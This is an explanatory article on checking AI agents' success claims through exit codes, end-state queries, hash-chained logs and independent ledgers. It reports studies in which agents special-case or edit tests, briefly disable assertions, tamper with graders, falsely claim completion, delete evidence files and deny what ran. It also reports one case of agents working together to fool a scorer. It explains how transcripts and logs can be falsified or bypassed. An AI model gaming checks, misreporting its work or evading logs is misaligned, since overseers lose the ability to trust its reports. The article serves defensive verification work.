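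If the results are easy to guess, the agent should add a random value to the file before hashing it, so that the verifier can't discover the results by hashing guesses. The agent reveals the random value together with the results.

A commitment also shows that a result existed by a certain time. If the verifier received the hash at 10:00, somebody had the file by then. The verifier or another party has to record the time, because an agent can write any date inside the file. The file could still be months old, so the verifier can issue a nonce at 9:50 and require it in the results. A file that contains the nonce and matches the 10:00 hash must have reached its final form in those ten minutes, although it may still include older results.

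Logs kept outside the agent extend the idea to a sequence of events by including the hash of each entry in the next one.

Committing to a result early doesn't make it true, and an agent can exploit the method by making several commitments. Before the outcome is known, it could send one hash for "all tests passed" and another for "one test failed", then later reveal whichever is convenient. Both commitments would be valid, so a verifier should accept only one per task or require the agent to reveal every result it committed to.

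## Exit codes, test results and checks of the end state

A developer who doubts the message about the 412 tests will probably look for an exit code first. Every command produces one, so nobody has to plant a value or repeat the work to get it.

### From the process to the harness

When a program ends, it gives the operating system a whole number called an exit code. Linux and macOS keep only the lowest eight bits, so the code is between 0 and 255. A code of 0 means success, and the meanings of the other codes vary by program. The Python test program pytest, for example, returns 1 if a test failed, 2 if someone interrupted the run and 5 if it found no tests.

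The operating system holds the exit code until the process that started the program collects it. If the harness started the test program directly, it gets the code from the operating system, and the model can't change it. Usually a shell runs the program instead, and the harness gets whatever code the shell passes on. Some harnesses keep one shell open for the whole session. Because that shell doesn't exit after each command, the harness has it print the code and then looks for it in the output. This is weaker evidence, because an agent's command can print a similar line or change how the shell behaves.

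An exit code that the model repeats in its own text is only a self-report. Its likelihood ratio is near 1, meaning the model would be about as likely to write it whether or not the run succeeded. An exit code of 0 that the harness collected from the system shows that some process ran and reported success. It supports the claim "all 412 tests pass" more strongly the less often the same command would return 0 after a failed run.

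### When 0 does not mean that the tests passed

Several ordinary habits can turn a failed or empty test run into a 0.

| What happened | Why the code is 0 | Check that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent piped the test output into a program that shows only the last lines | A pipeline normally returns the code of its last command | Run the tests without the pipe, or turn on the shell's "pipefail" option |
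| A wrapper script swallowed the error | The script went on to a command that succeeded, such as printing "Done" | Add a test that must fail, then run the same script |
| The run found no tests | Some test programs treat an empty run as a success | Compare the number of tests that ran with 412 |
| The tests ran on an older version of the code | The older version does pass | Record a hash of the code in the same run, or break the code on purpose |

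Agents have a good reason to shorten output with pipes, since this leaves more room in the context window. Empty test runs often come from a mistyped filter. Go's test command, for instance, prints "ok" and returns 0 when no test matches the filter. If a home-made script returns the number of failures as its exit code, 256 failures come out as 0 because the system keeps only eight bits.

*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) describes how a misread exit code affected a study of cheating agents. Claude Sonnet 5.5 worked on 40 programming tasks, and a scoring program compared its claims with signed records of its commands. Ghosh had committed in advance to propose a larger study only if at least one run involved tampering or at least three contained false claims of success. The scoring program found no tampering and two false claims, which met neither condition.

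Ghosh then discovered that the program had treated the exit code of a compound command as the test result, so a failed test run followed by a successful command to display a file had counted as a pass. With that and a second fault corrected, the program found five false claims, enough to go ahead. In all five, the agent had reported passing tests before running any, and corrected the report later. Ghosh kept the original decision as the official result.

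A deliberately failing test would have exposed the first fault. The developer copies the agent's finished work, adds a test that asserts something false, and runs the same command the agent used. The run should report 413 tests with one failure and return a non-zero exit code. If the code is still 0, something is hiding failures. The developer can detect this without knowing in advance whether the cause is a pipe, a wrapper, a filter or a fake test program that always prints "412 passed".

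Adding a failing test doesn't detect stale code, because the test fails whichever version it runs on. To detect stale code, the developer can break a function that the tests cover. If everything still passes, the tests are probably running on another copy of the code, such as an installed package or an old build, though they may also never check what the function returns.

An agent could skip three tests, add three trivial ones and still reach the expected count of 412. Most test programs can write a results file that lists every test by name and whether it passed, failed or was skipped. Comparing those names with a list from before the run catches the substitution.

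### Agents that change the tests

All of these checks depend on the tests still checking what they used to. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often agents pass tests that no honest solution could pass. They took tasks from LiveCodeBench (short programming problems) and SWE-bench (bugs from real software projects) and changed the tests to contradict the written specification. In the one-off version, one test requires a wrong value, while in the conflicting version, two tests require different results from the same call.

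The instructions told agents to follow the specification and not to touch the tests, so every pass counts as cheating. Nobody has to judge whether the agent earned it. For SWE-bench, the researchers also confirmed that neither the known correct fix nor the unchanged program passed.

Newer models were tested on these tasks in two studies from November 2026, Ghosh's study and *The Memory Trap* by Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues.

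| Study | Tasks | Impossible tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | SWE-bench, one-off | GPT-5: 76% |
| Zhong and colleagues | SWE-bench, conflicting | GPT-5: 54%; Claude Opus 4.1: 50%; o3: 49% |
| Zhong and colleagues | LiveCodeBench, one-off | GPT-5: 2.9% |
| Liang and colleagues | SWE-bench, conflicting | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8: 28–30%; Claude Fable 5: 18% |
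| Ghosh | LiveCodeBench, one-off | Claude Sonnet 5.5: 43%; Opus 5.5: 5.6%; Haiku 5.5: 3.3% |

The rates on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks have fallen, but part of the drop could come from the set-up, because Liang and colleagues counted runs that reached their limit of 300 messages as honest. The rates also depend heavily on the instructions. A stricter prompt cut GPT-5's rate on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks from 92% to 1%. In Ghosh's study, adding the sentence "Do not special-case tests to make them pass" reduced Sonnet 5.5's cheating from 22 of 60 tasks to one. Each figure therefore describes a model under particular instructions, so the 43% and the 2.9% are not a fair comparison between Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.

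Agents also cheat on tasks that can be completed. *CheatBench* (2026), which covers ten categories including mathematical research and office work, found that cheating is still common among frontier agents.

Agents cheat in two main ways, which need different checks. Every cheat in Ghosh's baseline runs was a special case, meaning that the program recognised the tested input and returned whatever the test expected. The exit code is then a genuine 0, the count is right, and the test files match the originals, so these checks miss it. Special cases are easy to find in other ways. When Ghosh asked for a final report, the model named the special case in all 55 instances, although Sonnet and Opus had mentioned it in none of 52 when they weren't asked. A language model that read the code and the record also caught all 55.

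An agent can also make tests pass by editing them. Liang and colleagues had agents keep notes on what they learned over ten sessions of updating outdated tests, where that was the right repair. The agents then faced 50 cases in which the test was correct and the code, which they couldn't change, was broken. Sonnet 5 altered the test so that it no longer caught the defect in 82.3% of runs with its notes, compared with 3.2% without them. The same kind of notes raised Opus 4.8's cheating on the impossible SWE-bench tasks from 29% to 74%, but barely affected Fable 5.

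In one of the 50 cases, a permission check gave an unknown role administrator rights. Agents with notes hid this defect in 33 of 60 runs, and in 30 of those the test now required that an unknown role be allowed to delete things. Across all the cases, Claude models that had taken notes for ten sessions hid defects by changing a test's expected value or input. None deleted a test or an assertion, so a developer could not have detected the changes by counting tests.

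If the developer runs the original tests from a copy that the agent can't reach, the agent's edits to the tests don't affect the result. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) uses this method on impossible tasks to distinguish edited tests from special cases in the program. If the agent's program still passes the contradictory test after the researchers restore the original file, it probably contains a special case. Ordinary projects have no contradictory test, so the developer needs some tests that the agent has never seen. Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests from agents reduced cheating to almost zero, but the agents solved fewer of the normal tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided most of that loss and prevented edits, but it didn't prevent special cases.

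Some agents weaken a test and then restore it. In three of Ghosh's runs, Sonnet 5.5 disabled the impossible assertion, ran the tests, and restored the file in its next step. Only the record of tool calls revealed the edit. If a developer had taken the exit code from the middle of such a run, they would have gotten a 0 from a version of the test file that no longer existed.

Agents can also interfere with the grader, meaning everything besides the test files that decides whether a run passes. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites a team at the University of California, Berkeley, whose agent scored 100% on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified by making every test report a pass. The usual defence is to grade somewhere the agent can't write to. After the agent's isolated environment has stopped, Ghosh's system copies the files out and runs hidden tests on the copy in a new environment.

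METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test worked together to find a general way to fool or tamper with the test's automated scorer, and that this effort grew into an attack on the company Hugging Face. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that on 19 July, five agents ran commands on OpenAI's research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

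### Querying the end state

Even an accurate exit code describes only one command, and every command can succeed while the task fails. In *RUIBench* (2026), a test of agents that control robots, Claude Code claimed completion in 82.1% of its failed attempts and OpenAI's Codex in 70.9%. In one comparison, telling the agent which of its actions had failed lowered this share only from 87.5% to 81.2%. The main figures are rough because they come from 30 tasks with one run each.

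An end-state check ignores the commands and looks at what the task was supposed to change. For "I sent the email", the verifier looks in the recipient's mailbox, and for a flight booking, in the reservations database. Such a check needs a few precautions:

- The verifier should query the system with its own account, because output from the agent's tools may be something the agent produced.
- It should look before the run as well. A reservation that already existed proves nothing afterwards.
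- It should wait until the agent has stopped and any queued work has finished, since a mail server can accept a message and deliver it minutes later.
- It should look for changes that nobody asked for, such as a second booking.

The benchmarks tau2-bench and AppWorld grade an agent by checking the end state, regardless of how the agent describes its work. In tau2-bench, the agent serves a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a phone company. After a shop task, the benchmark compares the actual database with the expected one. After a phone task, it tests the customer's connection, for example whether it is fast enough. AppWorld gives agents tasks in simulated apps for email, payments, music and shopping, then runs tests on the apps' data.

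Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, used these grades to find out how often agents claim success after failing.

| Setting | Failed runs | Agent claimed success |
|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench, airline | 393 | 45% |
| tau2-bench, shop | 895 | 47% |
| tau2-bench, phone company | 442 | 3% |
| AppWorld | 1,879 | 75.8% |

On tau2-bench, the rates ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Advani sorted these runs by searching the agent's last message for phrases such as "successfully" or "has been processed", and a manual check of 200 runs agreed with 91.5% of the labels. The method may still slightly overcount false successes. If an agent processed a refund correctly but forgot to change the address, it would fail the task, and its true statement about the refund would count as a false success.

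The AppWorld figure needs more caution because it comes from older models, such as GPT-4o, and covers only runs in which the agent recorded its own verdict. Advani also left out two agent designs that recorded "success" whenever they finished, regardless of the outcome.

The phone company's 3% in the table may be due to the simulated customer holding the phone and being able to check whether the problem is gone. That could discourage false claims or expose them before the conversation ends. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis because there were only 15 false successes in that setting and the tasks differ in other ways.

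Advani also tested whether language models could find the false successes by reading the conversations. Advani measured this by AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and no judge exceeded 0.65 on tau2-bench, even with the full task specification. The judges tended to accept confident closing messages as evidence of success. They included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better. But Ghosh's judge had an easier task, because a special case is visible in the code. A database records whether a refund reached the right account, so querying it is more reliable than reading the conversation carefully.

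Asking the agent for an explicit verdict may help a little. *CodeActionBench* (2026), another robot benchmark, has agents file a report when they stop, with a yes-or-no claim of success. In three configurations, agents falsely claimed success in 15.0% to 34.2% of failed attempts, well below the rates in *RUIBench*. This is partly because attempts could run out of time or tool calls before the agent made any claim.

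### Completion markers

Many harnesses end the session when the model calls a "done" tool or writes a marker such as COMPLETED, without checking the end state. In a tau2-bench example from *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026), the task required a connection speed of at least 200 Mbps, but the model called "done" at 27.5 Mbps and the harness stopped.

To measure how reliable such signals are, Wang and colleagues had models end each message to the customer with one of four tags: gathering information, ready to act, partly done or completed. They worked out the correct tag by replaying the conversation up to that point in a fresh copy of the environment and reading its state. In the phone company's tasks, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were right more than 90% of the time before acting and almost 90% after finishing, but only 6% to 12% in between. In most of the errors, the model chose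 a stage that the task had already passed.

GPT-6 Astra made the opposite mistake. When the researchers ignored a formatting error, it was right every time in the middle of a task, but it recognised completion only 48.1% of the time and otherwise reported an earlier stage. A harness that waited for the model's completion marker would often keep working on a finished task.

The tags can also change when the task hasn't. In a separate set of scripted tasks, Wang and colleagues removed a tool that the model needed for the last step and added a note that another system would handle that step. The share of responses that falsely reported completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%. Some models may have taken COMPLETED to mean that they had nothing left to do themselves, which would point to an ambiguous tag rather than dishonesty, but the harness would stop too early in either case.

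Wang and colleagues then replayed 336 recorded sessions under two rules for stopping.

| Outcome | Model's marker decides | Events in the environment decide |
|---|---|---|
| Ended correctly | 114 | 164 |
| Broke off because the marker was missing | 62 | 0 |
| Stopped before the task was done | 8 | 0 |

The two zeros follow from the design, because the second rule doesn't use markers. The remaining sessions were unfinished under both rules. Missing markers did far more damage than false ones, and a different harness could have asked the model again instead of stopping. The replay is therefore good evidence against relying on markers alone, but it doesn't show that models often claim to be finished too early.

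*Bounded Loops* (2026) takes the same approach further by leaving the decision to a check that the agent can't write to. It points out that someone still has to measure how often this check accepts unfinished work. For example, a reservation query that looks only for the customer's name would accept a booking for the wrong day.

### Marker files that agents delete or overwrite

Some actions don't change a database, so a verifier may look for a file that the action should have left behind. In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (October 2026) tested how well such evidence survives. They gave 15 models a routine data-processing task in a folder that also contained a planted Python file with the same name as a module in Python's standard library. Python often searches the working folder first, so a program that imports the module gets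 the planted file instead. Programmers call this module shadowing.

The planted code wrote a marker file to disk and then loaded the real module, so the agent's task continued normally. A monitor outside the agent's environment logged every change to the files. The researchers counted the planted code as having run only when both this log and the agent's command history supported that conclusion. It ran in 62 of the 90 trials.

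| At the marker's path when the trial ended | Planted code ran | Planted code did not run |
|---|---|---|
| The original marker | 52 | 0 |
| Something else | 4 | 1 |
| No file | 6 | 27 |

Checking only whether the marker file existed would have missed six of the 62 cases and raised one false alarm. Reading the file's contents would have avoided the false alarm but missed ten cases. The false alarm came from an agent that noticed the planted file, rewrote it, ran Python from another folder, and then saved its own report at the marker's path. In other trials, GPT-5.6 Luna deleted the marker once and overwrote it with a summary of its work another time. Both actions destroyed the evidence, and the log doesn't show whether the agent was hiding something or tidying up.

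The agents' own reports were much less reliable than the marker file. In 49 of the 62 trials in which the planted code ran, the agent's final report did not mention the problem. In three of the other 13, the agent denied that the code had run, although the file-system log had recorded 2, 6 and 19 executions. The agent in the trial with 19 executions was GLM-5.3.

These denials may have been honest errors. In half of the trials, the planted file replaced a module that other libraries load in the background, so the code could run without the agent importing it by name. Six trials per model are too few to show much about which models are more likely to make such denials. The study does show that a log outside the agent's environment can expose them after the file has changed.

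### How the end state came about

*SCOUT* (2026) instructs its judge to accept a correct final state regardless of how it came about or who produced it. That rule is probably enough for a customer who only wants a refund, but a verifier can't use it to establish what the agent did, because another program, a colleague or an earlier run may have produced the result.

An agent can also produce the right result without doing the work. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026), researchers removed tools that agents needed for their tasks, but the agents sometimes delivered the correct output anyway. In 91 of 100 such cases checked by hand, the agent had written the answer directly without calling any of the required tools. The tasks came from public datasets, so the models may have memorised the answers in training.

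Other agents complete the task but break rules along the way. Advani cites a study by Cao, Driouich and Thomas that found procedural violations, such as skipping required policy checks and inventing communications, in 27% to 78% of the runs that an earlier version of tau2-bench had graded as successes. The study relied partly on language models to identify the violations, so the exact range is uncertain. But the benchmark could not detect any of them, because a refund looks the same in the database whether or not the agent checked the customer's identity first.

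## Logs kept outside the agent

A log of the run could show whether the agent checked the customer's identity before the refund, if the agent could not write to or change that log. Several programs can keep such a log, and each can record a different part of the run.

### Where to keep a log

| Who writes the log | What it can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The model | What it meant to do, and why | Everything that never reached its context window |
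| The harness | The requests and results that it passes on | What a program does once it has started, and anything the harness drops or changes |
| The sandbox | Processes, exit codes and file changes | What happens on other machines |
| A network gateway | Calls and messages sent through it | Local work, and traffic that takes another route |
| The service acted upon | The effect, such as a delivered email | What the agent did elsewhere, and often who was using the account |

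A log that the model writes is only a self-report, and the harness's log is the transcript. The sandbox, the gateway and the service can each keep a separate record of the same events outside the harness. Such a record is independent only if neither the model nor the harness can write to it.

The best place to keep a log depends on the action. A test run starts and ends inside the sandbox, so a sandbox log can show which program file ran and which exit code it returned. The file's path would reveal a fake test program with the same name as the real one. A mail server would have no record of the run. When the agent sends an email, the sandbox may record only that some process opened a network connection, while the mail server records the recipient, the time and whether it accepted the message. A developer who wants to check "I ran the tests and emailed you the results" therefore needs both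 logs.

### Hash chains and checkpoints

Someone may edit a log long after the run. A hash chain makes such edits visible by including the hash of each entry in the next one:

h_i = H(h_(i−1), entry_i),

where H is a hash function such as SHA-256 and h_0 is an agreed starting value. Here is a chain of three entries, with invented hashes shortened to four digits.

| i | Entry | h_i |
|---|---|---|
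| 1 | 10:00, agent edits billing.py | a41f |
| 2 | 10:04, test run ends, 411 passed and 1 failed | 7d02 |
| 3 | 10:05, agent sends its closing message | c93e |

If someone changes entry 2 to "412 passed", a verifier who recomputes its hash gets e65b instead of the stored 7d02. The editor can replace 7d02 with e65b, but then entry 3's hash no longer matches, because c93e depends on 7d02. Deleting entry 2 or swapping it with entry 3 breaks the chain in the same way.

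However, anyone can compute H. The editor can also compute a new hash for entry 3, say 20d8, and the chain a41f, e65b, 20d8 is as valid as the original. To detect the rewrite, the verifier needs a record that the editor can't change. If the developer had sent c93e to a colleague at 10:06, the colleague's copy would not match 20d8. A hash that another party holds for this purpose is a checkpoint. It protects every entry up to that point, but no later ones.

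Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested these properties on a simulated log of 10,000 agent actions. With a hash chain alone, their verifier caught an edit or a deletion at nine of ten positions, missing only the last entry, which has no successor. It also missed every fork, a second version of the log that splits off from the original and is valid in itself. Comparing the log with checkpoints on a public blockchain exposed every fork.

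An intruder can still rewrite anything logged after the latest checkpoint. With one action per second and a checkpoint every 100 actions, that is at most the last 100 seconds of the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues put the cost of recording checkpoints for 100,000 actions at $2.30 on a network built on top of Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. They consider a blockchain worthwhile mainly when the parties to a dispute never agreed on anyone to hold the checkpoints. A developer can give them to a colleague or use a time-stamping service instead.

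The idea of linking hashes goes back to *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991). Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) set out the general rule behind dating a file with a nonce and a commitment. Unpredictable content in the file shows that it was created after some moment, and an event that others can observe, such as the publication of its hash, shows that it existed before that event.

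*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) deals with an attacker who takes over the logging machine. In this scheme, the machine protects each entry with a secret key, then replaces the key with a hash of it and erases the old one. An intruder finds only the current key, so they can't change older entries without being detected. A trusted machine elsewhere holds the first key and can recompute the others. In this and every other design described here, entries written after the takeover are worthless as evidence.

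### What Merkle trees add

A verifier needs every later entry to check entry 1 of a plain chain against a checkpoint. This is slow for a log with a million entries and reveals a lot of unrelated material. A Merkle tree avoids both problems by combining hashes in pairs. In the example from transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures*, four records have the hashes A, B, D and F. Hashing A and B together gives C, hashing D and F gives G, and hashing C and G gives the tree head, a single value for the whole log.

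To prove that record 1 is in the log, the log's keeper sends the record with B and G. The verifier hashes the record to get A, combines A with B to get C, combines C with G, and compares the result with a tree head received earlier. The keeper has to send two hashes for a log of four records and 20 for a log of a million.

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a tree for logs that keep growing. An untrusted log keeper must prove on demand that a given entry is still present and that the current log is consistent with what an auditor saw before. Both proofs stay short as the log grows, and the system could answer more than 8,000 such audits per second. Crosby and Wallach also stress auditing, because a dishonest log keeper is unlikely to be caught if nobody asks for the proofs.

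A dishonest log keeper could still show one tree head to the developer and another to the auditor. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) addresses this by requiring several independent witnesses to sign each tree head before anyone accepts it.

### Transcripts with a single writer

All of these methods protect integrity, meaning that entries haven't changed since they were written. They do not show that the entries were true or that the log is complete.

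Dai and colleagues tested this on a real harness, the coding tool aider. They added a hash chain over aider's transcript and made aider falsify the transcript in 28 runs. In half the runs, it left out the model's first reply, and in the other half it added a made-up paragraph in which the model reported that every test passed. The chain was valid in all 28 runs because each hash covered exactly what the harness had written.

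Most harnesses don't even have a chain. Dai and colleagues used language models to examine the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, and found that only the harness wrote the records in every one. Three kept an append-only log, one of them with a checksum, and thirteen kept nothing that would help an outsider. A model from a second company agreed with 15 of the 16 verdicts and gave partial credit on the other, but no person checked these particular verdicts. The study left out Claude Code because its source code isn't public.

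Dai and colleagues tested whether a careful reader can tell that a transcript has been altered. They ran five harnesses on fourteen programming tasks, then made one change to each of 115 transcripts by removing or altering a message or tool output, or adding a fabricated one. Three language models and a panel of human readers judged the altered transcripts and the originals separately.

| Reader | Altered transcripts called altered | Originals called altered | Likelihood ratio of an alarm |
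|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | 9.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% | 2.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% | 2.0 |
| Human panel (majority of three) | 37% | 10% | 3.8 |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but its alarms were the least informative because it also flagged so many originals. Even Claude's alarms would be weak evidence in practice. If one transcript in 100 were altered, an alarm from Claude would raise the probability of tampering from 1% to about 9%. Dai and colleagues had revised their forgery method until Claude could no longer reliably pick the altered version when shown both side by side, so readers would presumably do better with clumsier forgeries.

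Omissions were especially hard to spot. When Dai and colleagues asked Claude directly whether aider's transcripts were faithful, it doubted 5 of 13 honest ones and 7 of the 14 with a missing reply, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It doubted all 14 with the invented test report, probably because they contained no output from such a test run.

Transcripts are useful for debugging. From transcripts, the same three models correctly named the fault the agent had been working on in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with at most 17% when they saw only the final code. But they overestimated how much of their evidence rested on something other than the agent's own words by 18 to 55 percentage points, so a verdict from a model that read only the transcript is not an independent check, even if it is confident and well cited.

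### Comparing two records

Dai and colleagues then had the sandbox keep its own record. It sends all traffic between harness and model through a logging proxy, and separately records every process and file change. Together these entries form a ledger that the harness can't write to. Software compares the ledger with the transcript, treating anything missing from the transcript as an omission and anything found only in the transcript as an invention or an alteration.

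This comparison found every missing reply and every invented paragraph in the 28 falsified aider transcripts. The harder tests used transcripts on which the comparison rules had never been run.

| Runs | Alterations found | Originals flagged for added or changed text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 on three harnesses, with the rules fixed in advance | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5 on two more harnesses, with the same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |
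| DeepSeek V4 Pro on five harnesses, with some exceptions added afterwards | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |

The last row is weaker evidence than the others. A harness legitimately writes some text that never passes between it and the model, so the rules need a list of exceptions. With only the exceptions that Dai and colleagues had named in advance, the comparison would have flagged 37 of those 115 originals, which is why they settled everything before the GPT-5.5 runs. To check that the rules weren't too lenient, they also compared 199 unaltered transcripts with the ledger of a different run, and the software flagged all of them.

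One of the two alterations missed in the first row changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in the last tool output of a run. The harness never sends that output back to the model, so the proxy had no copy of it. This gap matters for the developer with the 412 tests, because an agent often runs tests last. The sandbox's record of exit codes covers part of the gap.

The comparison also revealed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model requests several, the harness rejects the reply, prompts the model again, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In 28 unmodified runs with GPT-5.5, 37 of the model's 412 tool calls were missing from the transcripts, affecting 19 of the runs. Of the missing calls, 21 were in replies that requested several calls, and another 14 had an argument that SWE-agent doesn't accept.

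Because the harness refused these calls, the transcripts were still a fair record of what the agent did, but they were misleading about what it tried to do. An investigator checking whether an agent had ever tried to delete a database could have searched such a transcript, found nothing and wrongly concluded that it hadn't.

### A harness that lies to the model

If the harness gives the model false information, a proxy that logs model traffic will record it. Dai and colleagues created this situation by modifying another harness, mini-SWE-agent. Whenever the task's test failed, the harness replaced the output with a passing result and the exit code with 0 before either the model or the transcript received them. The transcript and proxy log therefore agreed, but both showed a pass for a test that had failed.

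The sandbox had recorded the exit code of the test process directly from the operating system. This record exposed all 11 runs in which the harness hid a failure, and raised no alarm in 14 honest runs. A second log writer therefore has to record what the programs did as well as what passed between the harness and the model.

The experiment also suggests that giving a language model more material to read can make its judgment worse. The agent fixed the fault in 12 of the 14 runs despite the false results, leaving two misleading runs in which the fault remained. Claude Sonnet 5 judged both correctly from the transcript alone, but when it also had the ledger, it said that both faults were fixed. Two runs are too few to measure an effect, but other results also suggest that models make poor use of a ledger. Having it barely changed how often they named the right fault, and software comparing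 the two records line by line, rather than a model, caught the alterations.

### When records can settle a claim

Even two accurate records don't settle every question. According to Zhao and colleagues, a claim can be checked only if it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, who writes those records, and the rule for reaching a verdict. Their example is a firm's claim about its document agent that "a person approves every external email".

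A narrower claim is that, in March 2026, every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm fell within an approval that a person had given beforehand for that recipient and that file. The agent keeps its own log, an authorization server records approvals, and a mail gateway records deliveries. The claim is supported if the records show that they captured every such email and that each one complied. It is contradicted if they establish one violation. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

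| Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step | Undecidable, because a configuration doesn't show what the agent sent |
| For one email, all three logs agree on the recipient and the file | That email complied, but the claim about March still depends on the others |
| For another, the agent's log shows a click on "confirm" in its chat window, but the complete approval log has no approval | Contradicted |
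| For a third, the agent's log mentions no approval, and the server has lost its log for that hour | Undecidable for that email |
| The agent's signed log lists three emails, but the gateway delivered four from its account | Undecidable for the fourth, because a person may have used the account |

The click doesn't count as approval because the agent's own software recorded it, and because the policy requires an approval from the server.

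The verdicts follow from the earlier argument about two histories that leave the same log. If the claim is true in only one of them, a rule that never errs has to answer "undecidable". One email that breaks the policy is enough to refute the claim about March, but to support it, the auditor needs records in which any violation would have had to appear. The auditor can't support the claim if the firm's agent could have sent one more email without changing anything that an independent party wrote. Adding signatures, hash chains or checkpoints to the agent's own log doesn't help, because an email that never entered the log changes none of them.

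Even a refutation can depend on a complete log. The violation in the third row is a missing approval, and we can establish that only because the approval log has no gaps for the relevant period. With the same email but a damaged approval log, the verdict would have been "undecidable".

The proofs assume that independent writers keep accurate records and that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them. The second assumption doesn't hold for every harness, since Dai and colleagues easily got one to log actions that never happened. A firm has little reason to invent its own violations, but a faulty harness might log an email that was never sent, so an auditor should check any violation against the gateway's log. The example is hypothetical, and nobody has yet measured how well auditors would do with this method.

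### Checking "I did not do W"

A developer can apply the same steps to the assumption behind "all 412 tests pass", which is that the agent didn't weaken the tests to get there. That assumption is too vague to check. A checkable version is that no process in the sandbox wrote to the tests folder between the start of the task and the closing message. If the sandbox's log of file changes shows even one write to that folder, it contradicts the claim. If it shows none, it supports the claim, provided that the log covers every process and nothing outside the sandbox could reach the folder. If the log has a gap, the claim is undecidable.

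A log of every write to the test folder would catch an agent that weakened a test, ran the suite and restored the file, because the log would contain both writes. Even a complete log of that folder would miss an agent that put a fake test program somewhere else. The developer has to anticipate this and include program files and settings in the claim.

The claim "I sent no emails" is harder to verify. The logs from the firm's mail server can support "no emails went out through the firm's server", but the agent might have used a webmail site. To support the broader claim, the firm would have to block every other route out of the sandbox. Making the narrower claim and stating it exactly is often more practical.

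A verifier who can accept a small risk of error doesn't need a perfect log. Suppose there is an initial 10% chance that the agent weakened a test, and the log would record 99 of 100 such changes. If the log shows no such change, the probability falls to about 0.1%. But the 99% detection rate has to hold for this particular agent. If the agent knows of a folder that the log doesn't cover and works from there, the chance of detecting the change is close to zero, and the probability stays near 10%.

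### Actions that bypass the log

The most serious weakness of a separate logger is that it records only the actions that pass through it. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that approves and logs an agent's tool calls. In trials with two agent harnesses that still had their own built-in shell, file and web tools, the model carried out the sensitive action with those tools and never contacted the gateway. The gateway's log was presumably accurate, but it couldn't show that the agent hadn't acted. The model wasn't necessarily trying to hide anything, since it had two ways to do the same thing.

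To prevent activity from bypassing the log, Dai and colleagues confined the harness so that the logging proxy was its only connection to the outside. In the 84 runs with GPT-5.5 on three harnesses, nothing connected by any other route. Kodathala suggests keeping all passwords and keys on the gateway, so that a tool that bypasses it can't log in anywhere.

Recorders can also miss events without anyone bypassing them. NovaFabric never makes the agent wait, so it drops or summarises events when its local storage is full. In Seyedkazemi Ardebili's test of ten scenarios, it recorded every expected call to a model or a tool server, but only about 65% of all the kinds of evidence that the scenarios called for, mainly because it doesn't yet capture some kinds. That may be enough to support a claim such as "I ran the tests". To support a claim that the agent didn't do something, a recorder should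 stop the agent when it can't keep up, or at least record that it lost something.

### Writers that work together

Two records are better than one only if the same party can't falsify both. In the experiments by Dai and colleagues, whoever operates the sandbox also controls the ledger's database and could rewrite it. The model provider keeps its own copies of the calls, which the operator can't change. Dai and colleagues retrieved these for all 708 calls in the first set of GPT-5.5 runs, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. For the two harnesses they added later, the provider returned copies of only 72% and 74% of the calls. The provider's copies also contain only model traffic, so they would not have exposed the harness that gave the model false information.

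The three records in the email example have the same problem on a larger scale. Different teams run the agent, the authorization server and the mail gateway, but they all work for the firm making the claim. Separating the teams protects well against a careless or dishonest team, but less well against a firm whose management wants a particular answer. A customer in a dispute with the firm would get better evidence from the recipients' mail servers. Cryptography doesn't remove the problem either. Seyedkazemi Ardebili acknowledges that whoever holds NovaFabric's signing key can produce a false record that passes every check.

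### Clocks and matching errors

Even if nobody has tampered with two logs, they can show events in the wrong order when their clocks differ. In the email example, the server logged an approval at 10:02:11 and the gateway logged the delivery at 10:02:15. If the server's clock was five seconds slow, the approval came after the email and the policy was broken. The safest solution is to have the gateway look up the approval before it delivers anything, because then the order doesn't depend on the clocks. A hash chain protects the order of entries only within one log, and it doesn't always protect their timestamps. In the ledger that Dai and colleagues built, the hashes cover the order and content of the entries but not their timestamps.

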